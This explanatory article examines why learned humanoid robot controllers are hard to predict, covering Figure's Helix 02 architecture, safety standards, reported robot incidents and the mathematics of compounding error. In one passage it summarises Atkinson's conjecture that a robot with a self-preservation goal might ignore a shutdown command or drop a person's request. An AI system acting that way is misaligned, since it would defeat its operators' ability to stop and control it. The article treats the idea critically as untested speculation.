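# Unpredictability and goal drift in humanoid robots: why a learned robot's behaviour is hard to anticipate

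## How a learned humanoid is controlled, and what it means to predict it

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body, with two legs, a torso, two arms, usually hands with fingers, and a head that carries cameras. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the software that moved these robots. *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (Fabisch, Petzoldt and colleagues, 2019) reviewed what real robots had learned and corrected the common belief that Atlas, the Boston Dynamics humanoid known for its back flips, had learned to move by trial and error. The few publications about Atlas described estimation and optimisation methods, and no machine learning for control.

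Developers now train much of this software by adjusting the millions or billions of numbers in a neural network until its outputs match recorded human movement or score well in a simulator. The trained network often works, but it contains no instructions that an engineer could read to learn what the robot will do in an unfamiliar kitchen. The people who build such a robot, run it or stand beside it have to anticipate its behaviour in other ways, and they sometimes get it wrong. Goal drift is a special case of this problem, in which the goal a system acts on changes over time, away from the one people gave it. Much of the evidence on both problems comes from simulated arms and software agents, which don't have to keep their balance, so the type of machine behind each result matters.

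### From a sentence to a motor

When somebody tells a robot to put the cup in the sink, several programs, stacked in layers and running at different speeds, turn this instruction into force at the joints. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes one such design for humanoids, in which a layer that handles images and language sits on top of a learned controller for the whole body. Helix 02, from the Californian company Figure, follows this pattern. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* documents three layers, called System 2, System 1 and System 0.

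The request first reaches the planner, the layer that splits it into steps. In Helix 02, this is part of System 2's job. System 2 takes in the scene and the request and outputs a series of "semantic latents", lists of numbers that encode the current step. Figure's examples of a step are about the size of "carry the bowls to the counter", so the cup request might become a walk, a grasp and a release. A person who intercepted the numbers could not read them.

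Other planners write their output in words. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026) built one for a Franka arm, a single robot arm at a table. The planner is a function $\phi : O \times H \times I \to T$, which maps the current observation, the history and the instruction to a tool call. The policy below it is $\pi_b : O \times S \to A$, which maps an observation and a short subgoal, such as "put the red cup on the plate", to motor actions. The policy never receives the original instruction. An operator can read each step before the arm moves, but any information the planner leaves out of the subgoal, such as the cup being fragile, doesn't reach the policy.

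A policy is the trained function that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction, into its next action. In Helix 02, System 1 outputs the movement. It takes input from the head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors and joint states, along with the latest numbers from System 2, and outputs a target for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers. Systems 1 and 2 together make up a vision-language-action model, or VLA. A VLA is a policy that developers build on a pretrained image-and-text model, and it turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

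When an arm reaches for a cup, the body's centre of mass shifts and the legs have to compensate. System 0, the whole-body controller, tracks System 1's targets while keeping the robot balanced. It takes in the joint state and the motion of the robot's base and sends a command to each actuator. Figure reports that this single network of 10 million parameters replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++.

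Such a controller can produce movements that differ from the policy's targets. *HWAM* (2026) describes a humanoid with the same division of labour, in which the lower layer adapts the policy's reference movement to the real dynamics of the body, and the body's actual response differs from the reference. Knowing every target from System 1 would therefore not be enough to predict exactly where the elbow will be.

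At the lowest level of control, each motor has its own feedback loop, which engineers usually write by hand. A common rule sets the torque to $\tau = k_p(q^* - q) - k_d\dot{q}$, where $q^*$ is the commanded joint angle, $q$ is the measured angle and $\dot{q}$ is the joint's velocity. The first term pulls the joint towards the commanded angle, and the second damps the movement. Figure does not describe its own version.

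| Layer of Helix 02 | How often it runs | Written or trained | What Figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 (planning, scene and language) | Not stated; 7–9 times a second in the first Helix | Trained | Size and rate |
| System 1 (movement) | 200 times a second | Trained | Size, and amount of training data |
| System 0 (whole-body control) | 1,000 times a second | Trained, in simulation | The exact reward |
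| Motor loop | Not stated | Not stated | The whole layer |

Figure published some of these missing details for the first Helix, which controlled only the upper body. *Helix* reports 7 billion parameters for System 2 and 80 million for System 1, but either number may be different in Helix 02. A larger omission is that Figure gives neither the number of attempts nor a failure rate for its demonstration of Helix 02, which unloads and reloads a dishwasher without human help in a sequence of 61 actions over four minutes.

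Outsiders can examine a comparable system in more detail on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 driven joints. NVIDIA's *VLA Workflow* explains how to record demonstrations by remote control, fine-tune the company's GR00T N1.7 model on them and run it over a whole-body controller, SONIC. *SONIC* (2025) reports that the controller has 42 million parameters, makes 50 decisions a second and streams commands to the robot at 500 a second. It also links to the code. This openness helps with diagnosis, but a person can inspect every number in a network and still be unable to work out from them what it will do.

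### The policy as a probability

Researchers write a policy as a conditional probability,

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_t, \ell),$$

the probability of action $a_t$ at time $t$, given the observation $o_t$ and the instruction $\ell$. An "action" can be a large object. *HAF-VLA* (2026), a humanoid policy, puts out a chunk of 100 future whole-body actions at a time, each with 26 effective control values, which makes 2,600 numbers for a single decision.

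The notation suggests dice, and some policies do draw their actions at random from a distribution. Chance is not the main difficulty, though. A policy that learned by plain regression, as the first Helix did, ordinarily returns one action for each input, so that all the probability sits on that action. It can still be hard to predict, and writing out a whole run makes the reason visible. Let $s_t$ be the full state of robot and room, of which the sensors pick up $o_t$. For a policy without memory, the probability of a run of $T$ steps is

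$$p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Nobody has all the information needed to forecast the run: the starting state of the kitchen, how the policy will respond to every view it receives, and how cups, water and people will respond to each movement.

Training determines the middle factor, and developers have two main methods. In imitation learning, they train a policy to reproduce recorded demonstrations. Operators drive the robot by remote control while it records its sensor readings and the actions they make it take. Training then reduces the distance between the network's output and the recorded action, summed over all the examples. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) credits large-scale learning from demonstration with the most compelling results so far in general robot manipulation. The sum measures how closely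 the policy matches the operator and has no term for whether the cup reached the sink, so training improves task success only as far as matching the operator does.

Figure says it collected about 500 hours of remote-controlled behaviour for the first Helix, then had a vision-language model look at each clip and guess what instruction would have led to it. So that robot learned to connect words with movements from captions that another model wrote after the fact.

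Reinforcement learning is the second method. The policy tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts it to increase the expected total, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$. The developer chooses the reward, and training determines the movements. An untrained policy's falls would wreck a real humanoid, so developers usually train in simulation. Figure trained System 0 in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments with domain randomisation, which varies properties such as friction and mass between environments so that the policy does not come to depend on a single simulator's physics. Figure had the network track more than 1,000 hours of human motion, mapped onto the robot's joints, rather than writing separate rewards for walking, turning and crouching.

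### Why nobody can list the path beforehand

Unlike a learned humanoid, a scripted industrial arm follows a programmed sequence of positions and times. The programmer can check the whole path against the safety fence in advance and know where the gripper should be at any moment. Surprises come from faults or obstacles. Agia describes robots now moving from such highly structured settings into homes, offices and shops, where nobody can arrange the surroundings to suit the program.

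In its simplest form, the arm runs open-loop, meaning that no sensor reading changes a movement once it has started. This makes the motion easy to predict but doesn't make the result any easier to predict. Galanti and colleagues compared their system with a planner that computed a full pick-and-place for the Franka arm and then executed it without sensor feedback. If the object slipped from the gripper, the arm still went through the placement with the gripper empty.

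A learned humanoid acts in a closed loop, in which each action changes what the sensors pick up and the new readings shape the next action. This lets the hand follow a cup that somebody nudges, but it also means that the hand's path is not fixed in advance. At Helix 02's stated rates, four minutes of work take 48,000 sets of joint targets and 240,000 rounds of actuator commands, and nearly all of them depend on camera images that have not been captured when the work begins. Small mistakes also affect later inputs, which is how compounding error starts. Fabisch and colleagues observed that control systems which couple sensing directly to action often behave in unforeseen ways because of the interplay between robot and environment. Engineers wrote many such systems by hand, so the problem did not begin with learning, but with a trained policy they can no longer trace the unforeseen behaviour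 back to a line of code.

Training shapes the policy's responses to the kinds of situation in the data, but it may leave its responses to other situations almost unconstrained. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use, such as another kitchen, a glass cup or evening light. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Helix 02 relied on data from the places where the robot would later work, which keeps the shift small.

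Figure's newer model, Helix 2.5, had no such help. The company pretrained it on recordings of human behaviour, fine-tuned a separate version for each of three chores, and tested the robot in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that had contributed no data. A Korean summary, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), copies the counts from Figure's chart. The robot completed 237 of 420 trials: 94 of 140 for making a bed, 87 of 140 for folding towels and 56 of 140 for collecting toys. The same network without the pretraining completed 35 of 420. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that these are company figures without independent peer review. The comparison varied the pretraining but not the home, so it is decent evidence that broad data helps in unfamiliar rooms, but it doesn't show how many of the 183 failures came from the unfamiliarity.

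### Predicting what, and for whom

Predicting what a robot will do can mean predicting its motion, the outcome or its goal, and a forecast can be right about one and wrong about another. A motion forecast covers where the limbs will go. An outcome forecast covers whether the cup ends up in the sink, unbroken. A goal forecast covers what the behaviour would still aim at if conditions changed, for instance if the sink were full or a second cup stood beside the first. "Goal" here means the result that the behaviour keeps tending towards. It does not imply that the robot wishes for anything or that a goal is stored inside the network.

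Fabisch and colleagues recount an old experiment in which a real seven-joint arm achieved the planned outcome but moved in a way nobody had planned. Researchers trained the arm to flip a pancake and catch it in a pan, with a reward for the pancake's flight and the catch. The arm also learned to give way vertically at the moment of the catch, which nobody had specified in the reward. This made the pancake less likely to bounce out.

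The reverse happened when Galanti and colleagues gave full instructions directly to a VLA on the Franka arm. The arm moved in nearly the same way whether the request was for vegetarian food, a dangerous object or every item except a cup. An observer who had watched one run could have predicted the motion of the next quite well, but would have been badly wrong about the arm's goal if they had inferred it from the instruction.

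Outcomes also look more predictable on average than individually. Infobae reports that Figure trained four models of the same size on increasing amounts of human data. Figure claims that, before starting the run with the most data, it forecast to four decimal places how well the resulting model would predict recorded actions outside its training data. This forecast of an average does not show whether a household's robot will manage to make the bed on a particular afternoon. The best available guide to that is a success rate of about two in three.

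Who is predicting matters as much. Before release, the designer has the policy, its training data, a simulator and as many test runs as the budget allows, and can use them to estimate success rates and search for bad cases. But the designer doesn't know the customer's kitchen or how the customer will word a request. The operator chooses the instruction and can see the room, but knows the policy only from watching it work. A bystander may not even have heard the request. Someone who walks in as the robot turns towards the sink mostly needs to know where its body will be in the next second or two, and can judge that only from how people usually move. In the dishwasher demonstration, Helix 02 shut a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot when its hands were full, so a visitor watching its hands could have missed both movements.

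Of the three things to predict, the goal is the hardest to check from outside, and it can be wrong in two ways. In goal misgeneralisation, the policy learns a goal that matches the intended one only in the training situations, so it competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations where the two differ. In goal drift, the system starts out pursuing the goal it was given, but that goal changes during a task or through further training.

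## Intended functions, unintended functions and malfunctions

A robot that does something unexpected may have learned the wrong goal, have a loose cable, or be under someone's remote control. These can look identical to a person across the room. Two safety standards for road vehicles define terms for telling them apart. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) presents both sets of definitions and describes their problems. The terms also apply to humanoids, whose own standards are at an earlier stage.

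### When something breaks, and when nothing does

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 deals with malfunctioning behaviour, which it defines as a failure or unintended behaviour of an item "with respect to its design intent". The item is roughly the whole vehicle and the computing that supports it. A failure can start with a random fault, such as a part wearing out, or a systematic one, such as a software bug present in every copy. Harm means injury to people, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. A robot has malfunctioned if, for example, its elbow sensor reads 20 degrees too high and its forearm swings into somebody as a result.

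Koopman and Widen point out that this approach assumes a system will be safe if it carries out its design intent perfectly. That assumption is hard to keep for a machine that relies on cameras and radar, because a sensor that is working perfectly can still miss things. ISO 21448, published in 2022, therefore covers what it calls the safety of the intended functionality. Its central term is functional insufficiency, a limit that contributes to dangerous behaviour even though nothing is broken. The limit may lie in the specification, if the requirements leave out a situation, or in performance, if the technology isn't good enough. A triggering condition is the circumstance that sets off the dangerous behaviour.

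One of Koopman and Widen's examples fits these terms well. A robotaxi was following an articulated bus, which is a long bus with a pivot in the middle. The car's sensors detected the back half of the bus, but its tracking software ignored that half and followed the front one, and the car drove into the back of the bus. Koopman and Widen mention no broken part. The tracking software presumably had this weakness all along, and following an articulated bus exposed it.

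ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous. The standard is about driving, so the kitchen robot examples below are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The robot puts a dry cup on an empty counter, as it did in hundreds of tests | It drops wet glasses in tests, so the developer restricts it to plastic cups |
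| Unknown | It works around a cat on the counter, which nobody tested | It pulls away a tablecloth that a child is holding, which nobody tested |

Developers deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting its use. They have to find the unknown ones first, and Koopman and Widen describe the whole method as shrinking that category until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. They add that the standard presumes developers can write a complete enough specification before release, which is a strong assumption for a robot meant to work in any home. Figure's trial of Helix 2.5 in unfamiliar homes was a small-scale search for unknown hazardous scenarios, but the published counts record whether the chore succeeded, not whether anything dangerous happened.

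### Why a trained policy strains the scheme

Both standards need a statement of what the system was supposed to do. Engineers can trace a line of hand-written code back to a requirement and compare the two. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) states that data essentially determine the behaviour of a learned component, whereas instructions determine the behaviour of a classical one. The white paper, written by certification experts in aviation, rail and cars, lists "specifiability" among seven main challenges. It covers only supervised learning that finishes before the system goes into service, which includes most imitation learning but not reinforcement learning.

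When a humanoid learns to fold towels from recordings, nobody writes down where each finger should go. The recordings are the closest thing to a specification, but they contain the operator's hesitations and habits as well as the folding, and nothing in them marks which parts the developer wanted.

Delseny and colleagues divide the gap between the wanted function and the learned one into three errors, which arise even when the code has no bugs. Let $f$ be the target function, $h^*$ the closest function to it that the chosen type of network can represent, $\hat{h}$ the best function obtainable from the training data, and $h'$ the function that training actually finds. If $d$ measures the distance between two functions, then

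$$d(f, h') \le d(f, h^*) + d(h^*, \hat{h}) + d(\hat{h}, h').$$

The terms on the right are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. They arise, respectively, because the network may be unable to represent the intended policy, the data are only a sample of the situations the robot will meet, and training may not find the best available solution. All three errors can be large even when every motor and every line of code works as designed. Because $f$ is unknown, a developer can test the robot on particular towels but cannot calculate how far its policy is from the one they wanted.

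This makes "malfunction" hard to apply. ISO 26262 counts unintended behaviour as malfunctioning, so an odd swing of the elbow from a trained policy might qualify. But if no design document mentions elbows, the swing doesn't depart from any stated intention. An engineer could defensibly call it an insufficiency of specification instead, but nearly every surprise from a learned robot would then get the same label, which would be of little help in deciding what to fix.

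Behaviour can be unacceptable even when developers have clearly stated that they intend it. Koopman and Widen cite a recall of a driving system that its developers had deliberately programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour, in violation of traffic law.

### Four cases, with a robot for each

For robots, it is more useful to ask whether anything broke, whether anyone intended the behaviour, and whether anyone intended the use. The answers give four cases, which can overlap.

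The simplest case is a fault. Adnkronos, the Italian news agency, describes a humanoid filmed on the ground in Beijing in August 2026, whose legs kept moving after the remote control had stopped working. Something in the control link evidently failed. But whether the robot should have stopped moving when it lost the signal depends on its specification, so even this case involves more than a broken part.

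An intended function can also perform too poorly. The open-loop Franka arm that Galanti and colleagues tested followed its design when it carried on with a placement after dropping the object. In a laboratory this wastes a few seconds, but the same design could hurt somebody if the object were a knife and a person had reached in to catch it.

Training can produce a function that nobody asked for. For example, the pancake-flipping arm learned to give way at the catch. The movement helped, so an unintended function isn't necessarily harmful, but the same movement would be a hazard if the arm were handing somebody a hot pan.

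The remaining case is use for a purpose nobody intended. Futurism mentions a video in which a man performs martial-arts moves and a Unitree G1, imitating him, kicks him in the groin. The robot was apparently copying his movements as intended, but the man was standing within reach of its leg, so the demonstration became more like sparring. This is probably an example of unintended use, though it is unclear whether Unitree's instructions rule it out. ISO 21448 gives designers some responsibility here too, because its definition of performance insufficiency includes failing to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, certain kinds of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

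In *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, Atkinson (2015) argued that autonomy adds faults of a new kind. He says he started from fictional machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and asked whether anything real could produce similar behaviour. He suggested that a shortage of computing time could. An autonomous system has too many possible actions to examine them all, so it takes short cuts when choosing what to do next. No practical planner can guarantee to find every conflict between a new goal and a standing rule. A robot might therefore drop a person's request because other goals rank higher, or a rescue robot with a built-in goal of self-preservation might ignore a command to shut down.

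Atkinson reports no experiment and calls his central mechanism a conjecture. He writes mainly about systems that hold explicit goals and search for plans, so his argument applies more to a humanoid's planner than to its policy. Most of his examples are better described as functional insufficiencies than as faults in the sense of ISO 26262. For example, a search that reaches its time limit and misses a conflict is still running as its programmers wrote it. His stronger point is that an autonomous system can be in so many different states that conventional tests can't give much confidence about the untested ones, whether or not the resulting failures count as faults.

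### What the reported incidents establish

In February 2026, Futurism reported the incident that most plausibly involved learned behaviour. A G1 lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China, hit the ground and thrashed its limbs in all directions. A man who appeared to be the operator had tried to catch the robot, and it struck him in the nose. He can later be seen squatting with a nosebleed.

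The footage shows this behaviour, but the explanation comes only from Eren Chen, who shared the video and says he works for Booster Robotics, a competitor of Unitree. He blamed a policy that Unitree had trained by reinforcement learning to do whatever it takes to stand up. A policy rewarded for getting upright, with no penalty for hitting bystanders, could well behave like this. Futurism adds that other G1s often, but not always, thrash after a fall, which is some evidence against a defect in a single robot. But the article includes no statement from Unitree, and a faulty orientation sensor might look the same on video. Even if Chen is right, classifying the thrashing depends on documents that nobody outside Unitree has seen. Getting up was an intended function, but the thrashing was either a movement that training added or the result of a requirement that didn't account for people nearby.

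Several other incidents involve kicks that somebody probably meant the robot to perform, though not at a person. Monitor's *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026) describes one in a botanical garden in Urumqi, Xinjiang, where a robot doing a roundhouse kick at a martial-arts show hit a child in the stomach. This reportedly happened in June 2026, and the robot was reportedly a remote-controlled G1. If so, a person started the kick, and the failure was letting a child stand so close. ENTER.CO's *Robot humanoide es empujado por un cliente y parece responder con patadas* notes that Unitree itself offers remote control and combat routines for the G1, so kicking is a function the company sells.

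A similar case followed in September. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), citing Reuters, describes a humanoid in China that kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged another blow and was unhurt. The robot ended with what looked like a bow or a martial-arts pose, which suggests it was completing a preset routine, though nobody has confirmed this.

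Press reports of two American incidents contain even less information. Qué!'s *Un robot humanoide viral agrede a un humano* (2026) reports that a humanoid nearly two metres tall hit a person in a cage in San Francisco. The cage suggests that this may have been an organised fight, in which hitting would be intended. Newsbomb's *Ρομπότ βγαίνει εκτός ελέγχου και επιτίθεται με κινήσεις καράτε σε άνδρα* mentions a dancing humanoid that swept away objects and tableware in a restaurant. Here too, the robot may simply have continued its routine in too small a space.

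Besides the robot with the moving legs, a running robot failed in Beijing in August 2026 when it couldn't stop. According to *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026), it was still at top speed well past the finish line when it hit a padded wall, stumbled backwards and fell in a shower of sparks. Landymore places the crash in practice runs for the World Humanoid Robot Games, while Adnkronos places what looks like the same crash at the World Robot Conference. Landymore couldn't independently confirm the video, but footage from several angles makes a fake less likely.

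He also describes Unitree's new "Superman" robot overrunning the line in training and hitting an electrical box. Two overruns in the same setting suggest poor braking or too short a track more than a broken part, so the best guess is that an intended function performed too poorly. The rules required autonomous runs in the competition itself, but this doesn't establish that either robot was running autonomously during practice, or that a trained policy controlled the braking.

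The most famous video is also the hardest to classify. It comes from Volga Store, a shop in Saratov, Russia, that uses a humanoid called Syoma, or Semyon, as a "consultant". According to Mint's *Russian store robot video viral*, a customer offered the robot his hand, got no response and pushed it lightly. The robot then moved towards him, swinging its arms and kicking, until staff got hold of it. Mint reports no injuries. The shop published the footage itself.

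Press reports offer at least four explanations, and each would put the incident in a different place:

- The robot was trying to keep its balance. A humanoid has to step or swing its arms after a push, and Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese outlet, explains that a disturbed sensor or a wrong estimate of direction could send it towards somebody nearby. But Kiến Thức also describes the robot as swaying, stopping briefly and only then advancing. A recovery step has to come before the fall, so a pause counts against this explanation. Mint, however, has the robot moving almost immediately.
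- A sensor failed, which would make it a malfunction.
- Somebody was operating the robot remotely. In that case the choice to advance was a person's.
- The shop staged the scene, and everything in it was intended. Jin (2026), in *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине*, mentions this version, and there is some support for it. Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem* notes that the shop uses the robot heavily in its advertising, including a series of videos in which Syoma goes on a date.

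In a statement quoted by Aktuálně.cz, the shop said that the robot got out of control for reasons that remain a mystery and then underwent a "restart of emotions", which doesn't explain its behaviour. The statement appeared on a Wednesday and dates the incident to the previous day, a Tuesday, but Mint dates the footage to 31 August, which was a Monday. This could be a reporter's mistake. ENTER.CO stresses that nobody has confirmed the robot was a G1 or given a technical explanation, and that the video can't show that the robot decided to attack anyone. Staging or remote control seems at least as likely as a learned reaction.

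Unlike these cases, which come from videos, the allegation against Figure comes from a court filing. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed a complaint on 21 November 2025 in federal court in the Northern District of California. He says Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns. According to Futurism's summary of the complaint, a robot suddenly malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* adds the claim that in impact tests the F.02 model generated more than 20 times the force that people find painful.

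Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure told the press it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods. The filing establishes that a safety engineer made the allegation, but it doesn't establish that the punch happened as described. "Malfunction" is also a loose word here, since none of these accounts identifies a broken part, a bug or a policy. According to the law firm DDG, the complaint also alleges that Figure had no formal system for reporting incidents and near misses. If that is true, the records that could establish the cause may not exist.

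| Incident | Case it fits best | Who or what chose the movement |
|---|---|---|
| G1 thrashing after a fall, China | Unintended function, or incomplete specification | Possibly a learned policy, according to Chen |
| Child kicked, Urumqi | Intended kick, unsuitable use | Reportedly a remote operator |
| Runner that couldn't stop, Beijing | Intended function performing poorly | Unknown |
| Legs that kept moving, Beijing | Fault | Unknown |
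| Shop robot, Saratov | Open | Unknown, possibly a person |
| Refrigerator, Figure | Alleged malfunction | Unknown |
| Developer kicked, China | Intended kick, person too close | Possibly a preset routine |
| Cage, San Francisco | Possibly an intended blow | Unknown |
| Restaurant dance, United States | Intended dance, unsuitable place | Possibly a preset routine |

A learned decision is not known to have caused the harm or near miss in any of the nine incidents, and there is a specific argument that it did in only one. Trained controllers may still have been involved. ENTER.CO reports that Unitree develops its robots' movements with imitation and reinforcement learning, so a trained network may have been moving the legs even where a person had chosen the kick. Viral clips are also a poor sample, since few people share videos of a robot that falls over and lies still. Evidence about how learned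 policies go wrong has to come mainly from experiments, where researchers know which controller was running and can repeat the run.

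## How small errors grow while a robot moves

A trained policy almost never reproduces a demonstrated movement exactly. If the hand stops a millimetre short of the cup, the next camera image differs slightly from the recorded ones, and the policy has to choose its next action from this new position. Small mistakes can grow in this way, which is called compounding error. It can ruin a run even if nothing is broken and the policy has learned the right goal.

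### A model of the growth

Let $e_t$ be the distance, after $t$ steps, between the robot's hand and the place where the demonstrator's hand would have been. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by $\lambda$ and adds a fresh error $\varepsilon$:

$$e_{t+1} = \lambda e_t + \varepsilon.$$

Starting from $e_0 = 0$, the first steps give $e_1 = \varepsilon$ and $e_2 = \lambda\varepsilon + \varepsilon$. After $T$ steps the sum is

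$$e_T = \varepsilon\,(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{T-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{\lambda^T - 1}{\lambda - 1} \qquad (\lambda \neq 1).$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, old errors fade and the total stays under $\varepsilon/(1-\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the total grows exponentially. With $\varepsilon$ = 1 mm, the formula gives these errors:

| $\lambda$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
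|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8 mm | 18 mm | just under 20 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.05 | 13 mm | 209 mm | about 2.6 m |

A ten-step test would show little difference between these robots. By step 100, the last one is off by 2.6 m, further than an arm can reach, so in practice it would have hit something long before then. Cutting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 mm through more accurate training delays this error by only 47 steps.

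The value of $\lambda$ depends on the policy and the machine together. A policy that steers back towards the demonstrated path lowers $\lambda$. But skilled operators make few mistakes, so their recordings contain few recoveries, and a policy trained on them may not have learned how to return to the path.

### Why balance is harder

A robot arm bolted to a table mostly stays where its motors hold it, whereas a standing humanoid falls unless something corrects it. The simplest model of the fall is an inverted pendulum, with all the mass $m$ at a height $h$ above the ankle on a rigid, weightless leg. For a lean angle $\theta$, gravity gives $mh^2\ddot\theta = mgh\sin\theta$, which for small angles becomes

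$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g}{h}\,\theta.$$

The growing part of the solution is proportional to $e^{\sqrt{g/h}\,t}$. With $h$ = 0.9 m and $g$ = 9.81 m/s², the growth rate is about 3.3 per second, so the lean doubles every $\ln 2/3.3 \approx 0.21$ seconds. Once the robot is falling, a lean of one degree becomes about 27 degrees a second later.

For a controller that makes 50 decisions a second, as SONIC does on the Unitree G1, this amounts to $\lambda \approx 1.07$ per decision if nothing corrects the lean. A faster controller gets more chances to stop the fall, although it doesn't slow it. Helix 02's System 0 can send about 210 rounds of commands in one doubling time. Real humanoids also bend at the hips, swing their arms and take steps, so the pendulum is only a rough guide to how much time they have to recover.

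### From quadratic to exponential growth

The theory of imitation learning began with a milder result. Suppose a policy picks a wrong action with probability at most $p$ at each step of the demonstrated path, and suppose that after its first mistake it never recovers, so that every remaining step costs 1. Over $H$ steps the expected cost is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} p\,(H - t + 1) = \frac{p\,H(H+1)}{2}.$$

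With a per-step error probability of $p$ = 0.001, a 100-step task loses about 5 steps on average and a 200-step task about 20, so doubling the task length $H$ roughly quadruples the loss. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this $H^2$ growth to the inability to get back on track after an error, and proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case.

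Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the damage grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, $H$. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that this guarantee depends on learning to match the expert's actions exactly, which is feasible for words or chess moves. A robot's actions are lists of real numbers, and it may set a joint to 31.02 degrees where the operator set it to 31. If every inexact action counts as a mistake, the probability of a mistake, $p$, is 1 and the bound is useless.

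Simchowitz and colleagues therefore measured the error in the actions. In their setting, an expert provides $n$ noiseless demonstrations of $H$ steps each. The learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions, and it can't practise or ask the expert anything more. They compared the error on the demonstrated path with the error when the learned policy runs by itself.

They also gave the learner what looks like an easy system, one that is exponentially stable. If two runs start from states $x_1$ and $x_1'$ and receive actions $u_k$ and $u_k'$, then

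$$\|x_{t+1} - x_{t+1}'\| \le C\rho^{t}\|x_1 - x_1'\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k - u_k'\|, \qquad \rho < 1.$$

Because $\rho$ is below 1, the effect of any disturbance fades, both in the system alone and under the expert's control. Even so, they proved that there are families of such systems in which a learner can reach an error of order $\delta$ on the demonstrated path, but in at least one system in the family, its error when controlling the system is at least of order $1.05^H\delta$, up to a ceiling. Over $H = 100$ steps, that is a factor of about 130. The result applies to every learning algorithm that returns a smooth policy, meaning one whose action changes gradually with the state, provided the policy's randomness is either absent or the same in every state. If the system may be unstable without control, the factor becomes $2^H$ and the result applies to every kind of policy.

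The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has its own expert, and each expert would destabilise the other's system. The demonstrations contain no deviations in one particular direction, so the learner has to guess how strongly to respond to them. If $a$ is the strength of that response and the policy copies the expert along the demonstrated direction, each step multiplies a deviation in the missing direction by $1 + \mu + a$ in one system and by $-(1 - \mu/4) + a$ in the other, where $\mu$ is a small positive number. A deviation dies out only if its multiplier lies between −1 and 1. The two multipliers always differ by $2 + 3\mu/4$, which is more than the width of that interval, so no value of $a$ makes deviations die out in both systems. Both systems would be stable if the learner did nothing at all, but then it would not be imitating the expert.

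Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on a simulated version of the hard system, which consists of four numbers and has no robot body. The expert keeps one of the numbers at zero, so any departure from zero is an error. They trained policies on 8,192 demonstrations and ran them for up to 32 steps from 80 starting points. Plain cloning, here a network trained by regression to output a single action, did worst of the learned policies. A diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them into an action, did better, and it improved further when it executed 4 or 8 actions at a time. Random commands eventually did better than all the learned policies, because this system settles down if left alone. During training, plain cloning's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in use rose, so a developer who checked only the held-out error would have thought the policy was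 improving.

None of this shows that real robots commonly behave this way. The authors built the system to be hard, and the theorem establishes only that such systems exist. A learner that knew the dynamics could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. The authors also prove that plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the demonstrations are spread out enough to cover the states around the expert's path and the expert's control keeps the system stable. Under some smoothness conditions, the error in use then grows only in proportion to $H$. The result for unstable systems doesn't cover a humanoid balance controller like System 0, which practised in simulation instead of learning only from a fixed set of recordings.

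### Why nearly identical runs diverge

The models above treat movement as smooth, and contact breaks that assumption. A fingertip that passes a millimetre above the rim of a cup exerts no force on it, but one that is a millimetre below catches the rim and may tip the cup over, spilling its contents. No fixed $\lambda$ describes how suddenly this 2 mm difference grows.

In a check for *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a test of robot policies in simulation, researchers replayed recorded runs without changing anything in the scene. Ten of the replays diverged from the originals after the simulator made one extra collision-detection pass. When the researchers repeated those ten without the extra pass, all of them matched the originals to the last bit. A disturbance from the contact calculation can therefore be enough to make two simulated runs diverge, though the check doesn't measure how often contact has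 the same effect on a physical robot.

Some policies also add randomness by sampling their actions. If the demonstrations include reaching round a bottle on the left and on the right, such a policy may pick either side. Agia notes that the sampled actions can vary greatly from one step to the next, and that a robot may collide with its surroundings if its policy switches between conflicting options.

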